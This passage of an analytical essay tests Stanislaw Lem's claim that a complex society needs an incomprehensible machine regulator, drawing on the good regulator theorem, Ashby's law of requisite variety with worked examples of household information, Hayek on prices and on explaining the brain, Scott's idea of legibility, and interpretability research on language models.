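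The theorem covers regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before it does any harm. Conant and Ashby illustrate this with a cow. A centre in its brain produces more heat when the blood cools, but this correction can begin only after the temperature has fallen. When icy air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold first, and the temperature in the brain rises without having fallen. Conant and Ashby call regulation that waits for an error "primitive", because it always leaves some variation in the outcome.

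They count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Their main step is to show that all the responses such a regulator uses in a given state of the system lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in one state it sometimes gave a response that led to a warm room and sometimes one that led to a cool room. It could make the outcomes less varied, and so lower their entropy, by always choosing the response that led to whichever outcome was more common overall. It would therefore not have been optimal.

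An optimal regulator may still use several responses that have the same result. If a room has a gas heater and an electric heater of equal power, a thermostat that chooses between them by tossing a coin regulates as well as one that doesn't, but the coin is unnecessary. Without it, each state of the system has exactly one response. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has this property, so its responses are a function, or *mapping*, of the system's states. They call such a regulator a model of the system. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe those as "unnecessarily complex".

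Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. A model usually means something that represents a system's parts or predicts what the system will do. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator that copied the system's state to its output would count as a model. So would a heater stuck on one setting, if that setting were the best response to every condition in the room.

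Wentworth also found that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Most real regulators have only indirect evidence, such as a thermometer reading. He shows that the argument works without this assumption, but it then shows only that the regulator behaves *as if* it had first worked out the state and then chosen a response, not that anything inside it works out the state.

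Other readers have reached similar verdicts. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, counts more than 1,700 citations of the original paper and reports that people still dispute whether it shows what it claims. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to cases where chance affects the outcome, but does not give "model" a richer meaning.

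Wentworth's repair does give the regulator a model of the system, under stricter conditions. The regulator must make the best possible decisions. It receives information in at least two stages and must store some of the first until the second arrives. Storage uses resources, so it keeps as little as it can. Depending on the later information, it can face many different decisions, enough that any difference in its beliefs about the system would matter for at least one of them.

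Suppose a doctor examines a patient in the morning and leaves the shortest possible note for a colleague, who must make the best decision from the note alone. If the only decision is whether to admit the patient, the note can be "yes" or "no". If the colleague might have to choose a drug, operate, or isolate the patient, the note needs to record how likely each diagnosis is. Wentworth proves that under his conditions the stored information must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state, which is a model in the ordinary sense.

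A machine that regulated a society would probably meet some of these conditions, since it would have to make many kinds of decisions with limited storage. But it wouldn't make the best possible decision every time, so the repaired theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

### Models in ordinary regulators and general agents

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, do not require a regulator to be optimal. In their version, an agent is anything with internal states, actions and sensors, and an observer decides which combined states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good states that it and its environment never leave once they are in it. For example, a thermostat is a good regulator if, given a suitable starting temperature, it keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees.

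They prove that an observer can interpret every such regulator as having beliefs about its environment. The agent and environment together never leave a certain set of joint states. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states paired with it in that set, and treats the agent as believing that the environment is in one of them. These beliefs always change consistently as new sensor readings come in, and they always imply that the goal is being met.

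However, the model may be trivial. The theorem covers even a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, and that belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects one by one, and whose internal states do follow the facts of the case. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. A good regulator of a society might resemble the detective, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

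In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show when the model must be substantial. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of subgoals such as "reach A, then B, then C". The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, *n*. The agent may fail fairly often, as long as its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can question such an agent can work out how its environment behaves.

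The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose one wants to know how often a valve sticks. The agent must press the valve's button 100 times. It succeeds if it starts by ringing a bell and the valve sticks at most 30 times, or if it starts by flashing a lamp and the valve sticks more than 30 times. A competent agent starts with whichever signal is more likely to succeed. One can repeat the question with other numbers in place of 30 to find where the agent switches, and work out from that the chance that the valve sticks.

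If P is the true probability of some change in the environment and P̂ is the estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.033 at depth 501. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment.

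The theorem guarantees little about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same formula at depth 501 allows an error of about 0.002, twice the probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and contain no usable information about the event. This would matter for a society, where many of the worst disturbances are rare.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model's average error was still low. When the agents learned to handle longer goals, the error shrank roughly as the theorem predicts.

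They also prove that the result doesn't hold for agents whose goals extend only one step ahead. Such an agent can perform perfectly while its behaviour reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. A regulator that only reacts to the present, as a simple thermostat does, may therefore need no predictive model. Whether a regulator has to contain one depends on the range and length of the tasks it can carry out, which neither Lem's "complex" nor Ashby's "variety" measures.

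The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment and doesn't act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate. The environment in these proofs still has fixed probabilities, but people in a society change their behaviour, sometimes because of the regulator.

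The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls it "surprisingly ambiguous" and adds that such a model need not capture everything about the environment. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for a set of probabilities that one could use to predict what happens next. They claim that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to recover these probabilities, not that the agent uses them when it acts.

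If anything, this counts a little against Lem's claim that nobody could know how the regulator works, because it describes a way to get information out of a black box without opening it. But there may be too much information for a person to read. In the experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a complete model is a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, which a patient person could read. With a million states and the same 5 actions, the table would have 5 trillion entries.

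## Whether a society needs a regulator with more variety than a human brain

Lem's main support for step 2, his comparison of an advanced society with a living body, also covers faults. In "Doubts and Antinomies" he writes that as a homeostatic system develops, it copes better with disturbances from outside but becomes more sensitive to disturbances from within. One of his examples is a patient with a heart block who is kept alive by an implanted device but now depends on somebody to supply batteries. Another is an astronaut. On Earth the body regulates the calcium in its bones, but in weightlessness the calcium passes into the blood, and people have to take over the regulation.

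These examples make it plausible that technology gives people more things to regulate, but they don't show that one regulator has to handle them all. The comparison with the body suggests that it doesn't. Lem says we control our own bodies only "within a narrow range of parameters". Glands, reflexes and the chemistry of individual cells do most of the regulating without the brain, so a body survives even though no single part of it matches the variety of the whole.

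Lem partly recognizes this difficulty. He says that nature gave the body its local regulators, but "no one can give us a very complex social system". This suggests that people will have to build the regulators themselves, but they could still build many small ones.

### What has to stay steady, and how often

The variety a regulator needs depends on which disturbances call for different responses, so a society has no single figure for it. Suppose a country has ten million households, and each can be in any of ten states that call for different responses. In one state the household needs nothing, in another its heating has failed, in a third it has run out of a medicine, and so on. If all ten states are equally likely and the households are independent, each household has a variety of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and together they have 33.2 million bits.

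How long would one person need to respond to all of them? Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. They count the different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Since English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. At that rate,

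33.2 million bits ÷ 10 bits per second = 3.32 million seconds,

which is about 38 days without sleep.

The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second, for people memorising binary digits, to 30 to 50 for recognising objects. At 5 bits per second, the 38 days would become about 77, and at 50 they would become a little under 8. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the figure of 10 as contested, but also puts the part of human thinking that handles one thing at a time at tens of bits per second. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted by The New York Times (2024), objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, and that including them would make the rate "vastly higher". He accepted the argument for conscious tasks, and deciding what a household needs is surely one of those.

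Better equipment might not help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article about brain implants, repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that typing through a very advanced implant may be no faster than making a phone call. The article also notes that all existing estimates come from people acting through their natural bodies, so nobody has measured what a brain could do through a different output.

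Lem's phrase about the "variability" of a human brain could also cover its internal states and sensory input, not only its rate of behaviour. The brain has an enormous number of internal states, and the senses take in far more than 10 bits per second. By Zheng and Meister's figures, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, enough to convey the state of all ten million households in about a fiftieth of a second. But Ashby's law counts responses, and internal variety helps a household with a broken boiler only if it leads somebody to do something different. Measured by responses, a brain has rather little variety, and a regulator that responds to every household individually needs more.

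This makes step 2 true for the example, but does little to support Lem's argument. The 33.2 million bits would fill about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph. A cheap computer could store them and look up each household's response in a ten-row table. The computer's variety would far exceed what one person could produce in the same time, but anyone who read the ten rows would understand it.

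The requirement also falls sharply under different assumptions about what the regulator has to do. The first row below is the original calculation. The second assumes that 99 per cent of households need nothing at any given time and that the other nine states are equally common among the rest. The last two assume that the regulator needs only totals.

| What the regulator responds to | Bits per round | One person's time at 10 bits per second |
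|---|---|---|
| Each household's state, all states equally common | 33.2 million | 38 days |
| Each household's state, 99 per cent needing nothing | 1.12 million | 31 hours |
| The number of households in each state | at most 191 | 19 seconds |
| The number of households in one particular state | at most 23 | 2.3 seconds |

The second row is an average and assumes that somebody has already condensed the reports as far as possible. The last two rows apply to tasks such as matching electricity supply to demand. Power station operators need to know how much electricity the country is using, but not who has switched on a kettle.

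How often the households change state matters as much as the level of detail. If they change once a year, they produce about 1 bit per second on average, and one official could process the year's changes in about 115 eight-hour days. If they change every day, the work takes about 115 officials on eight-hour shifts. If they change every hour, it takes nearly 2,800, still a modest number for a national administration. These figures assume that the work divides neatly among the officials.

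*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents (programs that choose their own steps towards a goal), applies Ashby's law of requisite variety to audits. An audit happens once, whereas a group of agents keeps producing new behaviour, so the paper concludes that an audit can't be the only form of oversight. It presents this as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof. It also requires that a regulator be able to measure whatever is legally protected, and that the measurement lead to a decision and then to an intervention, because otherwise having more possible responses makes no difference.

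Lem's comparison with "a human brain" therefore omits most of what determines the answer. It also assumes a single brain, though no modern government consists of one person. Suppose the country divides its households into 1,000 districts of 10,000. The official in each district must process 33,200 bits, which takes about 55 minutes at 10 bits per second. If each official then reports to the capital which of ten general conditions the district is in, the capital receives 3,320 bits and can respond in about five and a half minutes. Officials with ordinary brains can thus complete the whole round in about an hour, instead of the 38 days one person would need.

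The arrangement works only if the districts settle most cases themselves. If they pass everything up to the capital, as Lem's Philonous complained officials did under central planning, the capital must again handle 33.2 million bits.

The capital can still be in control under such a division. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats requisite variety as one of four requirements, alongside the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and agreement between the goals of a system's parts. In its example, a delivery company sets limits and incentives for its drivers instead of steering them at every moment. The company can also lose control of a small matter and keep control of larger ones. By this definition, a government that leaves broken boilers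 to the districts is still in control if people stay warm.

### When households depend on each other

The division can go further, until each household regulates itself. Ten million people then each deal with 3.3 bits at the same time, which takes about a third of a second, so no central regulator has to match the total.

Giving each household its own local decider works perfectly only if the household's best response depends on its own state alone. If a cold front breaks many boilers in the same region on the same day, the households' states are correlated and their total variety falls, which makes a central regulator's task easier. But if one household's best response depends on the state of another, each local decider needs more information. With ten neighbours to consider, a decider has to handle about 36.5 bits, which still takes under four seconds. If every other household had to be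 considered separately, each of the ten million deciders would need 38 days to handle 33.2 million bits.

A cheap night tariff for electricity is a small example of the problem. One household has good reason to start its washing machine at eleven at night, when demand is low. But if every household does this, eleven o'clock becomes the new peak, a result nobody wanted even though each household responded sensibly to the same information.

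Lem's claim about internal faults is strongest here. In a power network, a relay protects its line by disconnecting it when the load is too high. The load then moves to other lines, whose relays may disconnect them in turn, until a city has no electricity even though every relay has worked as intended. Lem used the Manhattan blackout to show how vulnerable a modern city is, and it is also a fair example of what can go wrong when many local regulators affect each other without coordination.

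In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig give a simple model of when such dependence favours a centre. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the owners of a café chain and the people who run its branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first note that a centre reduces the number of communication links. If *n* local units all deal with each other directly, there are *n*(*n* − 1) links, but a hub needs only *n*. For ten million households, that is about 100 trillion links against 10 million.

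Their model then asks who should own the assets, such as the ovens, given that ownership affects how much effort people put in. Two numbers matter. λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more a manager's effort produces when headquarters directs both branches' assets together. α, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the value of that effort a manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership strengthens a manager's incentive through λ, and local ownership strengthens it through α, because the manager has something to fall back on if negotiations fail. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if

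λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers can do nothing alone, α is 0 and any gain from coordination is enough. If they can get half the value alone, coordination must multiply the product of their effort by more than 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since central ownership also encourages headquarters to invest.

This is a model of incentives, not variety, so it can't confirm step 2. But it does describe the case where Lem's position would be most reasonable, in which local units gain a lot from coordination and can achieve little without it. Even then, the centre may need to handle only the connections between units, leaving the rest to them.

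### Prices and computers

A society may also be able to coordinate households without sending all their information to a centre. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argues that much of the knowledge an economy relies on is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He gives the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper has to know which ships have space this week, and that knowledge is soon out of date. Hayek concedes that experts may well be the best judges of scientific questions, but argues that almost everybody knows something about their own situation that no expert does.

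Hayek saw that the "man on the spot" needs more than local knowledge, because he also has to fit his decisions into the rest of the economy, where nearly any event might affect him. Hayek argued that he needs to know only how much harder or easier these events have made it to obtain the things he uses. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises and people who use it economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original event.

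In Ashby's terms, the price removes variety that most decision-makers have no reason to respond to. A price that can take 1,000 values carries at most about 10 bits. A household considering its own state and one such price faces about 13 bits instead of 33.2 million bits, and can process them in little more than a second. This is a strong reply to step 2, because it shows how households that depend on each other could adjust to each other without a regulator that matches their combined variety.

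Hayek admitted that the adjustments are never perfect. For some purposes, prices also leave out the very information that matters. A household that can't afford a medicine has no effect on its price, however great the household's need. A factory's smoke harms people who don't buy or sell its products. Prices can also respond too late, as in Philonous's example of the shortage of winter boots. Markets therefore do part of the regulating, and other bodies have to deal with what prices don't reflect.

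Oskar Lange, the Polish economist who chaired the country's cybernetics society, thought computers had settled the debate over planning in its favour. In the 1930s he had replied to an objection, which he attributed to Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins, that planners could never solve the thousands of equations involved in setting prices. He proposed that a socialist economy find its prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In "The Computer and the Market" (1967) he wrote that his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

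Lange regarded the market as an old computing device. It solved the same equations by feedback, but slowly and with swings such as the business cycle, and its trials cost people money. A computer could make its trial runs without disturbing the economy. But Lange wanted to keep the market, because some economic processes were too complex for any computer, he wrote, or would need one that was too expensive, and the market had "a much broader working capacity". He also thought that planners should check the computer's forecasts against what the market did. For long-term investment he preferred mathematical planning, because large investments change the conditions that today's prices reflect.

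Lange was right about speed, and a modern machine can easily handle the 4 megabytes in the household example. But speed doesn't answer Hayek's main objection, which is that the facts never reach a single mind. A computer that could respond to all ten million households in a second would still have to find out whose heating had failed. More computing power doesn't make up for missing reports, because a regulator must treat alike any cases it can't tell apart.

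Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI could weaken this objection too. Their model favours local ownership when only a local manager can hold the relevant knowledge, as Hayek would have expected. But AI systems can turn more of that knowledge into data that a company can copy and send elsewhere. They argue that a retailer such as Walmart can now learn from its sales records which customers like peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive. AI also increases the amount of information a centre can process. Both changes favour larger firms and less local independence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with these predictions, though existing studies of growing industrial concentration don't measure the effect of the very powerful AI they have in mind.

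The Canadian economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that the effect has to go in this direction. He argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down. A café chain puts many local decisions in a manual, while its skill in marketing and supply stays with the central staff. If AI makes that skill available to anybody, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Online marketplaces already provide central tools for payment and delivery, while a very large number of independent sellers make their own business decisions.

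Neither argument settles how far central regulation of a society could go. Sales records show what people bought at the prices and in the shops they had, but they may be a poor guide to what the same people would do in a shortage. Some of the local knowledge Hayek describes doesn't exist until a person on the spot has to make a decision. But Goldfarb's independent restaurants would still share roads, banks and a power supply, and somebody has to regulate those. Making information easier to get makes a central regulator more practical, but step 2 requires that one be necessary.

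### Making society simpler

A government can also reduce the variety it has to deal with. Suppose it has only four responses for the ten household states, and no response suits more than one state. It can then serve every household properly only if six states disappear. Safer boilers might remove one, and a rule that pharmacies keep a reserve of common medicines might remove another.

Rules of this kind can benefit everybody, and reducing variety in one place may allow more of it in another. When all drivers keep to the same side of the road, each gives up a choice that hardly mattered and no longer has to guess what the next driver will do. Standard screw threads reduce the variety of screws but let people combine parts from different factories, so they can build a greater variety of machines.

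A government can reduce the variety in its records without reducing the variety in society. Central planners work from statistics, which, as Hayek pointed out, group together things that differ in location or quality, though the difference may be decisive for a particular choice. If the ministry decides to record only whether each household "needs help", its files shrink from 33.2 million bits to at most 10 million. But the households are still in ten different states, and the ministry can no longer tell which response to send.

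The American political scientist James C. Scott described how the two kinds of reduction go together. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that governments make societies "legible", or simple enough for officials to read from a distance. They introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, partly because varied local customs made people hard to tax. His best-known example is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the eighteenth century. Foresters who cared mainly about timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which they could count and manage from tables. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did much worse because the old forest's undergrowth, dead wood and other species had helped to maintain the soil and limit pests.

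When the foresters reduced the forest's variety, they made it easier to describe, but they also removed many of its own regulators, which made it harder to keep healthy. The same could happen in a society. Informal arrangements between neighbours, or a shopkeeper who gives credit in a bad month, make a society harder for officials to describe, but they deal with many disturbances that the state would otherwise have to handle. A government that abolishes them may need more responses than before.

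In "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem wrote that customs and prohibitions which look irrational to an outsider have nearly always served to limit how spontaneously and diversely individuals act, because such variety could upset the social balance. This is probably too sweeping, since people also keep customs for reasons that have little to do with stability. Lem also thought that most societies, especially the older ones, had imposed far more restrictions than stability required, and that each society must have some best level between too many and too few.

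Lem argues that a government that treats some features of society as untouchable, such as private ownership, has fewer measures to choose from and may eventually be able to keep order only by force. He compares the result to a collapsing building held together with iron clamps, and says that tyranny, absolutism and fascism came about in this way. The point about having fewer measures fits Ashby's law, but his historical claim is much less convincing. Many governments have protected private property without becoming tyrannies, and some of the harshest have abolished it.

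Under Ashby's inequality, a regulator can also accept more varied outcomes. A government that can't prevent every local shortage may tolerate some, or pay compensation afterwards, without adding to its own variety or restricting anyone's behaviour. Lem expected a complex society to have less and less room for such tolerance, and he may be right about power grids and water supplies, which have to stay within narrow limits. But a free society doesn't need to hold most of people's daily behaviour steady.

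## Whether such a regulator must be beyond its builders' understanding

Step 3 of Lem's argument is that nobody can understand the regulator. To judge it, we have to know which of at least five kinds of understanding he meant. A woman who trained her own dog knows how it came to behave as it does, and she may know how nerves and muscles work in general. She can often say why it barked just now, and guess whether it will bark at the postman tomorrow. But neither she nor anyone else knows how all the cells in its brain connect. A maker of dice, by contrast, knows everything about his product but can't predict a single throw.

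| What a builder might understand | Question about the regulator | Lem's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its origin | How did people make it? | The builder knows |
| Its principle | How does it work in general? | The builder can know |
| Its mechanism | What does every part contribute? | Nobody knows |
| Its decisions | Why did it do this and not something else? | Nobody can count on an answer |
| Its future behaviour | What will it do next? | Nobody can say for certain |

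Lem's designer knows the black box's origin because he built it. Lem also calls the operating principle of a black box "very general and usually quite simple", though his examples, "centipedes walk" and "cats catch mice", state only what the animal does. Lem denies the other three. He writes that nobody can question the machine at every stage about the social consequences of its decisions and expect an answer, but he adds that human managers often don't know the consequences either.

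### Repeating and predicting

Lem's claim that brains, societies and very large black boxes have no repeatable algorithm is mainly about prediction. In the next chapter he describes a machine that counts against this claim. It has many keys and lights. The first press of one key turns on light T, the second W, the third D, and only the millionth press brings back T. At one press a second, the cycle takes eleven and a half days. Anyone who leaves sooner will think the machine behaves at random, though every press has a fixed result. Lem uses the example to show that experimenters can't detect every kind of order. But a person with the wiring diagram could name each light in advance, so failing to predict a machine from outside doesn't show that opening it would be useless.

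Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are a harder case for Lem's argument. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and a random draw then picks one. Engineers can instead make the model always take the most probable token. Apart from small rounding differences, it then does the same thing every time it gets the same input, and they can record every number it calculates.

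A language model run like this has an algorithm even in Lem's narrow sense, but its builders can't explain most of what it does, which makes it the opposite of the roulette wheel. We can therefore infer very little about whether people can understand a system from whether it repeats itself.

### The ditch and the aquarium

In Lem's comparison with a man who jumps a ditch, the man can't write down the mathematics of his jump because his brain controls it in a wordless "language" of chemical and nervous signals. To state the mathematics, he would have to translate these signals repeatedly into symbols, which quite different parts of the brain handle. Lem adds the story of a centipede that was asked how it knew which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth. It thought about the question, couldn't find the answer, and starved because it could no longer walk.

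Both examples concern what a creature knows about itself. A physiologist with cameras and electrodes can learn things about a jump that the jumper will never find by introspection, and Lem accepts this. He writes that evolution left out knowledge of the brain's workings because it was of no use for survival, not to hide it from us, and that if we want this knowledge "we must gain it ourselves". On this account, research can address our ignorance of the brain, so that ignorance doesn't show that "no one can know it".

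Another example is an aquarium of ciliates that an experimenter steers with a magnet. Lem thought that certain colloids might work as well, or chemical solutions in which an electric current deposits substances that change how well the solution conducts. In each case the builder knows where the whole came from but not how its parts work. These examples show that people can build something without understanding it, but not that they would fail to understand it if they studied its parts, as biologists do with ciliates.

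### The king's library

Lem's best argument for step 3 is that a machine's theory of society might stay too long for people to read, however often the machine shortened it. He thought physicists avoid this problem because they can study atoms, solids and planets at separate levels. A theory of society can't safely ignore either individuals or the mass of people, because sometimes one person decides what happens next and sometimes the mass does.

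The obvious reply is that a useful explanation leaves out most of the detail, and Lem himself illustrates this in the fifth chapter. He imagines a Mr. Smith who lives with his puritanical aunt and her lodger in a house with a glass front. Whenever the aunt goes down to the cellar, Mr. Smith kisses the lodger. A scientist across the street could try to predict this from the paths of all 3 × 10²⁵ molecules in the three bodies, but recording their starting positions would alone take about fifteen billion years. He could instead treat the house as a system of three bodies, two of which meet when the third goes downstairs.

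The short theory predicts the kisses very well, but it doesn't explain why Mr. Smith only sometimes holds the lodger's chin. Lem's imaginary physicists need more and more theory as they ask more detailed questions. In the same way, a king who wants all knowledge needs the camels, but one page may be enough to tell him whether the grain will last until spring.

Lem would answer that the story is a joke. He says that real people lack the regularity the short theory relies on, which exists in the sky "but not in an apartment". This is a fair warning about societies, where some questions about a regulator may have no short answer and people may not know in advance which ones.

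There is also no general way to find out. The American mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any fixed set of axioms can establish Kolmogorov complexity only up to some limit. Mathematicians working from those axioms can't prove that any particular object's shortest description is longer than that limit. So even if a regulator had no description that a person could read, it might be impossible to prove it.

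### Hayek on explaining a brain

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), published twelve years before Lem's book, Hayek made an argument that comes much closer to a proof. He distinguished "explanation of the principle" from explanation of the detail. Most people know the principle of a clock, but even someone able to build one couldn't say beforehand exactly how fast it would run. Scientists may know everything about how waves form and travel, but they will probably never predict the shape of one particular wave. Hayek thought that explanations of the brain face an absolute limit as well as these practical ones.

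Hayek and Lem drew on some of the same reading. Oliva reports in *The Road to Servomechanisms* that scholars widely trace Hayek's ideas about complexity to cybernetics. The bibliography of Hayek's *The Sensory Order* lists six pieces by Ashby, including his review of Wiener's *Cybernetics*.

Hayek holds that to explain something is to classify it, and he compares the complexity of a classifying device with that of the things it classifies. Suppose a machine sorts objects by whether they are red, round and heavy. Each object falls under three headings, but the machine has to tell apart 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. With 20 such properties, it has to tell apart more than a million. Hayek measures an object's complexity by its number of headings and the machine's by its number of kinds, so the machine is always more complex than the objects. He argues that a brain therefore can't fully explain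 itself or any other brain as complex, though a more complex brain might explain ours.

His other illustration is a calculating machine whose highest number is 999,999,999. Since 500 million pairs of different numbers add up to this figure alone, the machine can do far more sums than it can count.

But anybody with a pencil can work out that exactly 250,000,000,000,000,000 pairs of different whole numbers have a sum that fits on the display. That number has 18 digits, so two of Hayek's machines side by side could show it. His limit applies to a device that has to do everything inside itself, whereas people write things down, use computers and ask colleagues. His comparison also rests on two different measures. A device that sorts every possible object of a kind must be more complex than any one of them, but a scientist who wants to explain one particular brain doesn't need a separate response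 to every brain that could exist. Hayek could reply that an explanation must also cover how the parts would behave in other circumstances. That requires some generality, but he doesn't show that it requires more than a person with good equipment can manage.

Hayek still thought that people who knew only the principle of the brain might build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. He saw no contradiction in this, since we already build calculators to get answers we don't have. But somebody would still have to read the machine's output, and might then be in the position of Lem's king. The two arguments support each other here, because Lem's objection applies to the method that Hayek's argument allows.

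Even if one accepts Hayek's argument, it rules out only a complete account of the mechanism and the predictions that depend on one. People could still understand the principle by which it works. *Beyond Complexity* (2011) notes that commentators commonly use the argument to support Hayek's social philosophy, particularly his attack on the belief that people can design a society deliberately.

It also concerns a single brain, and Lem concedes that a society can jointly understand what none of its members understands alone. Nobody knows how every part of an airliner works, but one team knows the engines, another the wings and a third the radio. This works because each team can mostly ignore the insides of the other teams' parts. Hayek thought the mind couldn't be divided up this way. He wrote that the character of each mental event depends on its relation to all the others, so nobody can fully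 explain one without explaining the rest. Whether a regulator would be like that too depends on the actual machine, but if it were, adding more experts would help very little.

### Machines built without a plan

Lem doubted that engineers could copy evolution, because even a "cybernetic evolution" would take at least hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers now do something comparable in months. A *neural network* is a large set of simple calculations linked by adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at first. To train a language model, a program gives the network a piece of text and compares the probabilities the network assigns to the next token with the token that follows. The program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the right token more probable, and adjusts the weight that way. After training on trillions of tokens, the network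 can write. Further training favours the kinds of answers that people or automatic tests rate highly.

People choose the design of the network, the text and the test, but nobody chooses the weights. The result resembles Lem's aquarium, although there the individual ciliates were mysterious. Every part of a network is a multiplication or an addition that a schoolchild could check, but nobody understands how the parts are arranged.

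Before Lem, the British mathematician Alan Turing expected that people might not understand the workings of a machine they had taught. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child. He remarked that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing thus distinguished understanding a machine's mechanism from predicting its behaviour, which Lem tends to treat as the same thing.

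Lem put his hopes in perceptrons, the early neural networks developed by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In 1961 a critic, Mortimer Taube, had listed the perceptron among machines that existed only in the literature. Lem answered that it did exist. It had a rough copy of a retina and artificial neurons connected at random, and it learned to recognise digits and letters through a fairly simple procedure. He admitted that it couldn't recognise faces or read texts and that no general theory of such devices existed, but he welcomed machines that worked "more or less". He also hoped that later perceptrons would help explain human intuition.

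Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, finds these pages astonishingly prescient and credits Lem with anticipating trained networks. Lem does seem to have anticipated the general idea that people would grow intelligent machines instead of writing them, but he had a different method in mind. Evolution tries out variations blindly, while a training program calculates which way to adjust each weight. Engineers can also stop a network at any moment, copy it, read every number in it and change one of them to see what happens. Biologists can't do this with a brain, and the builders of Lem's black box couldn't have done it with a tank of ciliates.

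### Reading a language model from inside

Interpretability researchers use these advantages to try to learn what happens inside trained networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of the network with about 30 million *features*, each of which tends to be active for something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme. For a given question, they could then draw a diagram showing which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

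When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state first instead of relying on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. But the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. Anthropic said that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse, and that the diagrams captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The researchers also took as given which earlier words the model drew on at each point, and didn't explain why it drew on those.

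In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a faster method, called the Jacobian lens. At each stage of its calculation, or *layer*, a language model represents every position in a text by a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes in these numbers affect what the model writes then or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. For every token in the model's vocabulary, this gave them a pattern of numbers that generally makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. They can then list the tokens whose patterns are strongest at any layer.

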